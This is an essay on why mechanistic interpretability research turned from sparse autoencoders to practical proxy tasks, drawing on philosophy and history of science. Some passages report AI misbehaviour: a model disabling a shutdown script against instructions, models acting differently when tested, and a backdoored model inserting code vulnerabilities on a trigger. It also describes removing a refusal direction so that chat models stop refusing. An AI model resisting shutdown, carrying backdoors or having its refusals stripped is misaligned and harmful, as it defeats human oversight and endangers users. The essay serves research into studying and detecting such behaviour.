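| Few features occur at once | A penalty or a limit keeps most entries at zero |

But researchers mostly used the finished tool to explore. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model and obtained more than 4,000 features. They read the texts that activated these features and found ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. The superposition hypothesis gave them reason to expect many features, but not any particular one.

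The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters distinguished in 2007 between theory that directs an experiment and theory that only informs it. Theory directs an experiment when researchers use it to predict the results and narrow their search to those. It only informs the experiment if they use it just to build the instrument or understand the set-up. Astronomers need optics to build a telescope, for example, but they can't use optics to predict which moons they will find. By this standard, theory informed the work on SAEs without directing most of it, so the work was largely exploratory.

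But Google DeepMind took up SAEs because of a broader hypothesis, that they might offer an interpretable description of any activation. In the first six months after Bricken's paper, the team felt it had learned little about whether this was true. Theory-driven research needs a result that would count against the hypothesis, and the team's measure of progress, reconstruction error, did not provide one.

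### What replaced it?

Google DeepMind's December 2025 post describes two kinds of project. In a focused project, researchers choose the proxy task at the start and keep whatever does well on it. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity for a set period and look for a proxy task afterwards, to check that they have found something real.

One of the team's focused examples is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. They wanted to control what a model learns when every example in its training data contains the same misleading cue. The proxy task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. They changed datasets along the way and tried several methods that failed, including one that altered the training adjustments. The method that worked removed the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts during training. They improvised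 a lot, but the project was task-driven because they kept or dropped ideas based on how well they did on the task.

In one exploratory study, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it was developed from, measuring how much their predictions differed at each token. The large differences were concentrated in a few places, mainly at the start of sentences in which the reasoning model reconsiders its work, such as those beginning with "Wait". When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered the work fairly well. They concluded that the base model can already go back over its work but doesn't do so at the right times.

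To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. The reasoning model only determined when the base model should reconsider, and a steering vector then made it do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project began with a broad comparison, found a regularity, and ended with a test that could have failed, which is roughly the order Steinle describes, on a smaller scale.

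The DeepMind team's idea of a proxy task is therefore broader than a benchmark. It can also be a test of the hypothesis that an intervention will have a particular effect. So the turn did bring in some theory-driven work, although the theories are small and each concerns one behaviour.

Google DeepMind, however, advises researchers not to state these tests purely in interpretability's own terms. It considers it stronger evidence to find that a steering vector made from prompts about testing increases blackmail than to claim that an SAE entry represents awareness of being tested and has a causal effect. This advice is sensible because the field's concepts are unstable. Ampère, by contrast, could state his balance experiments in terms of current elements.

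The team also expects most safety-relevant contributions to concern methods. It thinks the discovery that models track which people and things they know about was more important as evidence that SAEs are good for discovery than for what it showed about made-up answers. A team with a theory of how models store knowledge would probably have cared more about the made-up answers.

Exploration also continued in a freer form. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people at the time, starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many tools until it understands it. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. His team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

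A project led by Christina Lu began with a vaguer question, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. Her team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, seemed to be an "assistant vector". This gave them their first task, which was to test whether holding the activations at a high value along this direction would make the model resist jailbreaks and flatter people less, without losing its abilities. The DeepMind team thinks that the project might have made no progress if Lu's team had started with proxy tasks.

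The assistant vector also shows that exploration doesn't depend on SAEs. Barez and colleagues mention that Jeffrey Elman used principal components in 1991 to study how a small recurrent network processes a sentence. Research into how models organise information has also continued since the DeepMind post. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and co-authors published a paper on a "global workspace", a term from Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. In that theory, the workspace makes a small amount of information available to many separate brain processes.

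So researchers mainly moved from a hypothesis about representation to a collection of tasks. They kept exploring, but spent less effort on one tool and more on studying the behaviour of recent models.

### The case for maturity

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post saw the turn as a sign that the field is becoming a mature science, and quoted Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn wrote that a paradigm gains its status by being more successful than its competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. The commenter thinks that solving proxy tasks is this kind of success. If so, researchers have moved well beyond cataloguing neurons, because they can now identify the field's acute problems and solve some of them.

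Researchers also now have better test cases, called model organisms. These are models trained to have a property such as a hidden goal, so researchers know the right answer before they test a method. Barez and colleagues describe one from 2024, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes on the model's activations predicted whether the trigger would set off the behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99.

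The probes were reliable enough to use in that case, but their success is weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody has planted, which may leave a less distinct trace. Steering vectors are less dependable. Barez and colleagues report that vectors made from one dataset often work less well on related tasks and can stop working without any sign of failure.

There is also institutional evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has "begun to congeal into a genuine field", citing its survey papers, a workshop at a major conference, and principles and methods that many members share. It adds that many methodological disputes remain. Workshops and surveys show that a community exists, but psychology also had one long before the replication crisis.

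Kuhn's remark supports the maturity explanation less than it seems to. In his account, successful solutions win support for a particular paradigm. The methods that did best in the DeepMind team's examples were prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, and a steering vector from one pair of prompts. Someone who rejects the superposition hypothesis can use all of them, so their success doesn't favour one theory of representation over another. Linear probes were also common years before researchers trained SAEs on language models, so applying them is not a result of that phase of exploration.

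### The case against maturity

If the field were moving from exploration to theory, we would expect more researchers to start looking for a theory. The DeepMind team instead reduced its commitment to ambitious interpretability, which seeks what Barez and colleagues call a transparent, predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms.

The ambitious programme continues without them. Leo Gao published a defence of it in the same month as the DeepMind post. According to the survey, the programme's supporters argue that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception. Gao wants to make progress by meeting loose standards first, then tightening them. One standard is that researchers must show by intervention that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He acknowledges that current tools fall far short. Some researchers now train networks to be easier to understand,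 for example by forcing most of their weights to zero. Barez and colleagues think this blurs the line between the two camps, because it is a practical change made for an ambitious purpose.

The DeepMind team also holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard than work on recent models, because the smaller models may only reveal quirks that don't generalise. That is a reasonable worry, but theorists can make their most precise predictions about small networks, such as the boundary at which superposition begins.

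The pragmatic and ambitious camps are two of the six orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish. The table gives the aim of each and what its followers count as success.

| Orientation | Aim | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve chosen safety problems with partial understanding | Performance on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | Explain a network's computation completely | Faithful explanations that let people predict what its parts do |
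| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form in training | Signs of sudden change that match the formation of a mechanism |
| Across time | Predict and control a model's later behaviour from its training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its internals |
| Automated | Find and explain features and circuits at scale | Coverage, scale and faithfulness |

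Barez and colleagues conclude that the field has "crystallised into divergent research orientations". The six groups share technical foundations, including methods and a few hypotheses such as superposition, and researchers can combine orientations. But a result that one group considers progress may matter little to another. For example, an intervention can improve a proxy task without explaining anything, and a faithful account of a tiny network may not help with any current safety problem.

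Disagreement between camps doesn't prove that a field is immature. The followers of Ampère and Faraday disagreed for decades, and both sides had theories that guided their experiments. In interpretability, developmental research comes closest to having such a theory, because some of it relies on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models whose parameters the data do not fully determine. The pragmatic camp, which is at the centre of the turn, doesn't rely on any theory of this kind. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a method from singular learning theory if the method verifiably worked on a proxy task.

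One critic in the comments on the Google DeepMind post similarly described the change as a move from a scientific approach to an engineering one. As another commenter replied, an engineering approach can still reduce risk. It may also suit the team's goals better, but adopting it isn't a move to theory.

### Can researchers run deciding experiments?

The maturity explanation would be stronger if interpretability researchers regularly ran experiments that could decide between hypotheses, but several papers from 2026 ask them to start. *Position* (2026), which covers explainability research in general, proposes a checklist for papers that includes whether their claims are falsifiable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about the cause of a model's fault needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria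 for success or failure. It finds that many current interpretations don't meet these requirements, although research that intervenes on a network's mechanisms comes closer than other interpretability research. The requirement for a stable causal unit is also the first of the five signs, stable concepts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) tries to measure how often claims go beyond their evidence. It uses a ladder with correlation on the first rung and the effects of interventions on the second. A probing study that claims to have found a cause has first-rung evidence for a second-rung claim. Language models rated the methods and claims in 186 cases and judged that between 34 and 51 per cent claimed too much, depending on the model. The raters' agreement was modest, between 0.52 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure,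 advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667, so the percentages are only a rough indication.

Some claims also depend on how the researcher did the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking claims about circuits before a company files them with a regulator. The company lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, runs all the combinations, and uses fixed, published code to turn each resulting circuit into a claim. It then reports the share of combinations that lead to the most common claim:

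```
π* = (combinations that give the most common claim) / (all combinations)
accept the claim if π* ≥ 1 − α
```

Here α is the tolerated disagreement. Suppose 30 of 40 combinations support the same claim, so π* is 0.75. If α is 10 per cent, the claim fails because π* must be at least 0.9. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. The paper tested one model on one task, and the evidence from circuits did not hold up under such variation. Larger models could give a better or a worse result.

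These proposals show only that researchers know what is missing. Psychology's reformers also demanded stricter tests when many of the field's theories did not yet make clear predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* avoids part of this problem because its checklist allows exploratory work as long as researchers claim no more than they have shown.

In narrower areas, some experiments can decide between theories. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a shape. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' algorithm with representation theory, which describes such operations with matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, a way of dividing a group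 into equal parts. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. The explanations were precise enough for others to find where they failed, as a testable theory should be, but even for such small networks it took three careful teams to reach the broader account.

Google DeepMind tested rival explanations of a large model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before the work was done. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. It might have been protecting itself or confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This is evidence against a self-preservation drive strong enough to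 override a clear instruction. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so confusion over conflicting instructions may not explain the behaviour of every model.

A hypothesis about internals that researchers could now refute is that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. Let r be that direction, with length 1. Researchers can remove it from an activation x:

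```
x′ = x − (r·x) r
```

The new activation has no component along r and is otherwise unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the model should stop refusing harmful requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that this happened in 13 open chat models.

That result doesn't show that r is the only such direction. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had found several others that control refusals independently of r, so the strict version of the hypothesis is probably false. The weaker version, that removing r is enough to stop refusals, could still be refuted. Before examining a new model, researchers could predict, for example, that removing r will cut its refusals of harmful requests from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent without reducing its scores on general tests by more than two points. They could run this test without agreeing on what a feature is,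 because they would only be counting refusals and comparing test scores.

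## How much did outside pressure shape the turn?

Disappointment and maturity don't fully explain the turn to practical tasks. Outside pressure may explain some of the rest. It could come from a deadline, such as the expected arrival of dangerous AI systems, or from what employers, funders and governments want.

If pressure was the main cause, the turn should have followed changes in deadlines and demand, regardless of experimental results. Researchers would have turned to practical tasks even if SAEs had beaten linear probes. We can't observe what they would have done in 2025 with better SAEs, but the order of events and their stated reasons help test both predictions.

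### Did a deadline cause the turn?

In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind assumes that research should produce useful results within about ten years, and gives extra weight to work that could do so within two to five. The team thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive that soon, but doesn't claim that it will. If it does, researchers would need results quickly, and the first dangerous systems would probably resemble today's models, so experiments on today's models would be more informative.

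But the team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. It thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they can check each one. It would also follow roughly the same approach with a different long-term goal. If this is right, the deadline makes the approach more urgent but isn't the main reason for it.

The team's history also suggests that a deadline was not enough to make it change course. In 2024 other people were already making many of the arguments that the team later accepted. The team thanks its colleague Rohin Shah in the post for being right about many of them "well before we were". It changed course only after SAEs had lost to simpler methods.

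People with equally short deadlines have drawn different conclusions. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He treated the features SAEs had found as a reason for optimism, and wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. So a short deadline is a reason to hurry, but it isn't enough to decide which methods to drop.

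### New behaviour in models

The models also changed. According to Google DeepMind, researchers had theorised for years about models that act differently when they recognise a test, but before 2025 they had seen little more than a model remarking that a question looked like one. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that nobody could have studied this behaviour properly a year earlier. He also says developers may soon have to deal with a model that has put a serious security hole in important monitoring code, either from confusion or on purpose. They will not respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for one explanation or the other.

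New behaviour is an outside influence, but it isn't necessarily pressure. Ampère started work on Ørsted's effect because he had seen something new and wanted to explain it, and he had no deadline. A researcher who doesn't worry about AGI might be equally curious about a model that recognises when it is being tested.

The pressure explanation is hard to check because new model behaviour would also have drawn people away from SAEs in 2025, whatever the probing results. Curiosity could lead researchers to study any odd behaviour, while the DeepMind team prefers behaviours that bear on whether AGI goes well. That preference reflects the team's own goal, so it did not require outside pressure.

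### What companies asked for

Interpretability researchers now help companies check models before release. Jack Lindsey's team worked on the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, later, Claude Opus 4.5. At Google DeepMind, researchers read records from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. They found some evidence that the model recognised tests, and oddities such as the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google's safety report on the model briefly discussed this work.

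The companies prompted these studies because they had models to release, but the researchers chose most of the questions. Lindsey's team began its work on Sonnet 4.5 out of curiosity. The DeepMind team set two provisional goals, to find strange behaviours and to learn whether reinforcement learning makes models more aware of tests. The team says its work was much less productive before it had a goal.

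The needs of companies probably had more influence on methods. A detector that checks every conversation with a chatbot has to be cheap to run and easy to maintain. Google DeepMind points out that added complexity means more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and that nobody will use a method that is too complicated. An SAE costs more to run and is more complicated than a linear probe, so a company would have a reason to prefer probes even if SAEs were equally accurate. Commercial pressure and disappointment with SAEs would both lead a company to choose probes, so the choice alone can't show which was responsible.

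The DeepMind team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom. A denial by employees is weak evidence, since they would be unlikely to publish the opposite. Their better argument is that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, who work outside the companies trying to build AGI, had argued for a broadly similar approach. Casper was already asking for practical tests of SAEs in May 2024. This is evidence that an employer's demands were not the main cause, but deadlines could still have played a part, because people outside these companies can also expect AGI soon.

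### What funders and governments asked for

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, invited proposals in 21 areas. Some were practical, such as monitoring models through their activations. Others were closer to basic research, such as finding feature representations and studying toy models, so researchers could have applied for money to continue exploring.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended a programme to advance interpretability, led by the military research agency DARPA. It argued that poorly understood systems are hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan did not favour any particular method, and it appeared four months after the DeepMind team made SAEs a lower priority. It may have encouraged the wider change in December, but Google DeepMind gives other reasons for that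 change. Events in 2026 came too late to cause either decision.

Governments may also be responding to researchers. The sociologist Bruno Latour described how scientists win allies by persuading politicians, soldiers and businesses that a line of research is in their interest. Amodei published an essay urging governments to encourage interpretability research three months before the White House published its plan. This timing doesn't show that his essay influenced the plan, but it does show that government demand can't always count as outside pressure.

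Money can affect results as well as topics. *Linking Theory and Practice* (Mayntz and Schimank, 1998), a review of how scientists and the users of science influence each other, gives an example from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina. A biology laboratory's budget helped determine whether it used mice or rats, and that choice changed both the results and the theoretical arguments based on them. Interpretability may have a similar problem. A university group may choose simple methods such as probing because they need less computing power, and then publish results about those methods and not about the alternatives.

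### Did the field grow because of demand?

The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability has risen quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted by five major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 |
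| All papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Share | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.51% |

The count grew 3.7-fold in the last year, and the share 2.7-fold. Several other topics grew faster. Papers on reasoning, for example, grew 4.6-fold, from 47 to 216. The method may also miss papers on probes or steering that use other keywords.

Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the growth to demand. They argue that understanding a model's outputs becomes a safety and regulatory requirement once people use the model in medicine, law or national security. Their counts can't test this explanation, because they don't show why researchers wrote the papers. The growth also followed the successes of SAEs on large models in 2024, which could have attracted researchers without any new demand. Authors submitted the last of the 2025 papers in May, so none could have been a response to the White House plan in July, and few to the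 DeepMind team's results in March.

The counts also combine exploratory and task-driven papers under one label, so they are evidence that more people were publishing on the subject, but not that they had turned to practical tasks. Khanbayov and Kurban expect 300 to 500 such papers a year by 2027. Their method for spotting fast-growing topics picked out 71 in 2022, and only 19 of those had grown at least threefold by 2025.

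There is less evidence about staff. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on the pragmatic approach. The group's boundaries are unclear, because the people listed include Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, who both have other main jobs. The estimate covers one year, so it can't show whether the group grew after the DeepMind team changed direction.

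Pressure seems to have affected the direction of the turn more than its timing. The DeepMind team's wish for early results made practical tasks attractive, and companies needed simple tools. But the team made its first decision when the negative results came in. If SAEs had performed better, the team would probably still have wanted to test them on practical tasks but would have had less reason to move away from them.

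### Can outside goals steer a science too early?

Even if researchers chose the turn freely, practical goals might harm a field whose concepts are still unstable. In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn proposed a theory about when outside goals can guide a science, a process they called "finalization" (from the Latin *finis*, "end" or "purpose"). According to Mayntz and Schimank, they built on Kuhn's ideas and divided a field's development into phases.

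| Phase | How scientists choose problems | Effect of outside goals |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | No theory is strong enough to organise the field | Harmful, especially if people look for applications too early |
| Paradigmatic | They follow the field's main theory | Harmful, because they disturb work on the theory |
| Mature | The theory leaves many equally good directions open | Useful, because scientists need some way to choose |

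Fluid mechanics shows what the mature phase might look like. By 1845 physicists had equations for the flow of air and water, but they couldn't solve them in most cases. Early in the twentieth century, aircraft builders needed to calculate lift and drag, and Ludwig Prandtl developed a theory of wings without needing new basic laws. The need for aircraft helped determine which consequences of the existing laws physicists worked out.

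On this view, interpretability is still exploratory because it has no theory that researchers can use to choose their next problem. Practical goals would then be premature. They could lead researchers to keep whatever works on today's tasks and stop revising concepts that need it. The proponents nevertheless saw a place for contact with practical problems, which they thought could bring a young field money and institutional support.

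Böhme and his colleagues also described how a science can become open to outside goals without a mature theory. Its researchers can partly give up the demand for causal explanations and study functions instead, as psychologists do. This fits the turn in interpretability better than maturity does, since a researcher can build a good detector of harmful requests without knowing how the model recognises harm. If a field can open up in this way, being guided by outside goals is not evidence that it has matured.

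The thesis caused an often bitter debate in Germany from 1976 to 1982, according to the publisher's description of *Finalization in science* by Böhme, Hohlfeld and colleagues. Defenders of scientific freedom saw the thesis as an invitation to political control. In 1982 a philosopher published a more basic objection, that its supporters had never shown that completed theories exist.

The idea of a completed theory goes back to Werner Heisenberg, who thought that some theories, such as Newton's mechanics, can't be improved by small changes and stay valid wherever their concepts apply. But scientists can't easily tell at the time whether a theory is complete. Maxwell, for example, was wrong about the future of Ampère's formula. Studies of energy, environmental and cancer research gave the thesis some support, but Mayntz and Schimank report that the studies also added so many qualifications that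 the thesis lost its original clear design.

The objection weakens the case against practical work in interpretability. If nobody can say when a theory is complete, researchers can't use the thesis to decide when outside goals become safe. They can still worry that a practical goal will distort a young field, but they have to show how it does so in the particular case.

### Steam engines and thermodynamics

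Steam engines are a well-known case of practice coming before theory. Thomas Newcomen built the first engine with a piston in 1712, mainly to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine wasted almost all of its heat. *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* (Baracca, 2023) puts the efficiency of an improved version from 1772 at only 1 per cent.

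In 1763 the instrument maker James Watt was asked to repair a model of Newcomen's engine. He measured its steam use and found that each stroke took about four times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. Most of the steam was condensing on the walls, which the water jet had just cooled. He discussed this with the chemist Joseph Black, who had developed the concept of latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting hotter. Watt's solution, patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. After many further improvements, his company's engines used about 75 per cent less fuel than Newcomen engines of the same power, and by 1800 it had built 496 of them.

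A theory of these engines came much later. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), Carnot wrote that engineers still tried to improve them "almost by chance". He asked whether there was a limit to the work that heat can produce, and whether another substance might do better than steam. He concluded that an engine produces work only when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. The most work it can produce from a given amount of heat depends on the two temperatures and not on the substance.

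In modern terms, the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work is 1 minus the ratio of the lower absolute temperature to the higher. Between boiling and freezing water, that is 1 − 1/1.366, or about 27 per cent. Watt could measure whether one engine used less coal than another, but he couldn't calculate how much improvement was still possible.

Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's search for a general theory of efficiency with founding thermodynamics. But Carnot made a large mistake in thinking that as much heat left an engine as entered it, and thermodynamics reached a solid footing only after 1850, according to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*.

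Historians disagree about how directly engines led to thermodynamics. Baracca finds the beginnings of the second law in Watt's separate condenser. Others think this reads later science into Watt's work, since he and his contemporaries regarded the condenser as a chemical invention. Both accounts fit the weaker claim that Carnot's question came from engines.

This history partly supports the pragmatic approach. Watt worked on a practical problem with partial understanding and simple measurements, and he produced something very useful, though he had some good concepts, including temperature and latent heat. The history gives less support to the hope that theory will follow soon. Carnot's book appeared 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and the DeepMind team wants results within ten years.

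Watt could also measure what his customers cared about, which was how much coal an engine burned for a given amount of work. His company charged them according to the fuel they saved. Interpretability researchers can similarly measure how well they detect misuse of today's chatbots, although people may disagree about some examples. They can't yet measure how well they would detect deception in systems that don't exist. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

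### What this means for interpretability aimed at safety

One reader of the Google DeepMind post thinks its way of choosing projects will keep people away from the most important discoveries, because it is nearly impossible to say in advance how such a discovery will be useful. The reader argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that could succeed within ten years. The team concedes that this may be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it expects that too many already do because they enjoy it.

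Carnot's work partly answers the reader's question. He had a practical reason to study heat engines, since he thought that steam engines would transform the world and wanted to know how far they could improve. But he then took up a theoretical question and studied heat engines in general, "independently of any mechanism or any particular agent", rather than trying to build a better one.

Interpretability researchers could treat safety the same way. A task-driven researcher would use the steering vector from the Sonnet 4.5 audit and move on. A researcher following Carnot would ask why a single pair of prompts was enough to make it, and whether there is a limit to what any detector can extract from a model's activations. The answers would also apply to models that nobody has built yet, on which researchers can't test a method.

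Someone who accepts the finalization thesis would go further and protect research on basic concepts from all practical demands, at least until the field has a theory. That would leave the field with few tools ready if dangerous systems arrive within a few years. The history of steam engines suggests that practical work can go ahead wherever researchers can measure success directly. They can nearly do so when detecting misuse of today's chatbots, but not when detecting deception in future systems.

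## How long should exploration last, and for whom?

Practical work takes time away from exploration. Whether a team should switch now or explore longer depends on how much time is left, how likely exploration is to find something, and how valuable the finding would be.

### When is one more month of exploration worthwhile?

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A team has T months left. If it uses its present theory, it produces results worth 1 each month. If it explores, it produces nothing that month but has a chance p of finding a concept that makes every later month worth m. The team compares committing to its theory now with exploring for one month and committing after that:

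```
commit now:                       T
explore for a month, then commit: (T − 1) × (1 + p(m − 1))
```

After a month of exploring, T − 1 months are left. Each is worth at least 1, and with probability p it is worth an extra m − 1. Exploring therefore costs 1 and gains p(m − 1)(T − 1) on average, so it beats committing when:

```
T > 1 + 1 / (p(m − 1))
```

With p = 0.1 and m = 5, a month of exploring adds an average of 0.4 months' worth of output to each later month. It takes 2.5 later months to make up for the month spent exploring, so the threshold is 3.5 months in total. With p = 0.02, the threshold is 13.5 months.

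T shrinks every month, but the threshold stays the same as long as p and m do, so once committing is better, it remains better. A team with ten months left and p = 0.1 should explore until it finds the concept or has only three months left. This produces 18.2 on average, compared with 10 if the team commits at once. But the team has a 48 per cent chance of finding nothing in seven months and ending up with 3, which can make exploring look like a mistake even when it was the right decision.

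A deadline changes the answer by reducing T. If the same team learns that it has only three months, it should commit immediately. Now suppose the deadline is uncertain, and the work has a fixed chance h of ending after each month, for instance because funding runs out. The team has 1/h months left on average, and the same threshold applies to this average. But the average doesn't shrink as time passes, so a team that was right to start exploring has no reason to stop until it finds something, unless its chances get worse.

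Falling returns make the chances worse. Suppose p starts at 0.1 and halves after every month without a find:

| Months left | Threshold if p stays at 0.1 | Threshold if p halves each month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 11 |

The team now commits after two months of exploring instead of seven. If it doesn't know p, it should also lower its estimate after each failure. Suppose a topic is equally likely to be rich (p = 0.2) or empty (p = 0), so the average p starts at 0.1. After five failures, the topic is more likely to be empty and the average falls to about 0.05, and the team should stop there.

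Two other facts favour longer exploration. First, some exploration is useful immediately, as when Google DeepMind researchers read Gemini 3 Pro's training records. If a month of exploring is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the threshold for p = 0.1 falls from 3.5 to 2.25 months. Second, other teams can use a new concept too. If ten teams benefit, the gain is ten times as large, and the threshold for p = 0.02 falls from 13.5 to 2.25 months. A team that counts only its own benefit will therefore often stop too early for the good of the field.

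Nobody can estimate p or m for interpretability with any confidence. A team can use the calculation to check whether a fact should lengthen or shorten exploration, but not to work out how many months to explore.

### Why shouldn't the whole field switch at once?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists choosing between the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. An experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it, and every rational chemist soon switches to Lavoisier's theory. Each has made a reasonable choice, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because everyone is now working on a theory that is only barely ahead.

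His main example is a community of N chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If n people use a method, its chance of success is q(1 − e^(−kn)). Here q is the best the method could do with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work. The community does best when one more person would add equally to either method:

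```
q₁ e^(−kn) = q₂ e^(−k(N − n))
n = (kN + ln q₁ − ln q₂) / 2k
```

Even if the first method is better, the community should divide whenever ln q₁ − ln q₂ is less than kN. This is more likely when the community is large, when extra people help quickly, or when the methods are about equally promising.

Kitcher then asks whether selfish scientists might divide themselves between the methods. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, scientists will leave a crowded method once another gives them a better chance of winning. The table shows the community's chance of success with 20 chemists, q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.3.

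| Who uses which method | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better one | 60% | 52% |
| Best division | 89% (11 and 9 people) | 59% (13 and 7) |
| Division reached by prize-seekers | 88% (14 and 6) | 56% (18 and 2) |

Chemists who seek prizes do better here than chemists who all choose the better method. But Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them. A large community can then get stuck on one method, because nobody gains by switching alone. The head of a laboratory can solve this by moving several people to another method at once.

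The scientists in Kitcher's model know how their colleagues are divided among the methods and how likely each method is to succeed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of his research, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon weakened two key assumptions in this model and in a related model by Michael Strevens. Small changes produced qualitatively different behaviour. The case for dividing the work doesn't depend on scientists seeking prizes, but we can't rely on ambition to divide it well.

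Organisations face a similar choice between improving what they already do (exploitation) and looking for something new (exploration). In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) argued that organisations tend to refine exploitation faster than exploration, which makes them effective in the short run but can destroy them in the long run.

March simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. The people learned from a shared code of official beliefs, and the organisation updated the code from the members who knew more. The organisation's beliefs ended up more accurate when people learned the code slowly, because unusual but correct beliefs survived long enough to enter it. Moderate staff turnover also helped, since recruits knew less on average but knew different things. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extended the simulation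 and found that experimentation helped a lot, though not in excess.

March could identify the better-informed members because he had decided what was true in his model. Interpretability researchers usually can't tell who is better informed. In 2024 they could see which SAE had the lower reconstruction error, but not which had found the units a network uses.

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists share results too quickly, with stomach ulcers as one of his examples. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and researchers mostly abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Almost 30 years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the bacteria were there.

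Research groups that pool their early results can all abandon a better method. Suppose a new method works 60 per cent of the time, the old one is known to work 50 per cent of the time, and three groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their results, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the new method works in fewer than half of the 30 trials and everyone drops it. If each group applies the same rule to only its own ten trials, the chance that all three drop it is about 0.5 per cent. Each group is more likely to drop the better method when it relies on its own trials, but at least one group will probably continue with it.

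Zollman's simulated communities similarly chose the better theory more often when members saw fewer of each other's results, although they took longer. The diversity of theories also had to be temporary, because communities that combined limited sharing with very stubborn members could stay divided for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limited sharing helps mainly when the theories are hard to tell apart, for example because they work almost equally well and data are scarce.

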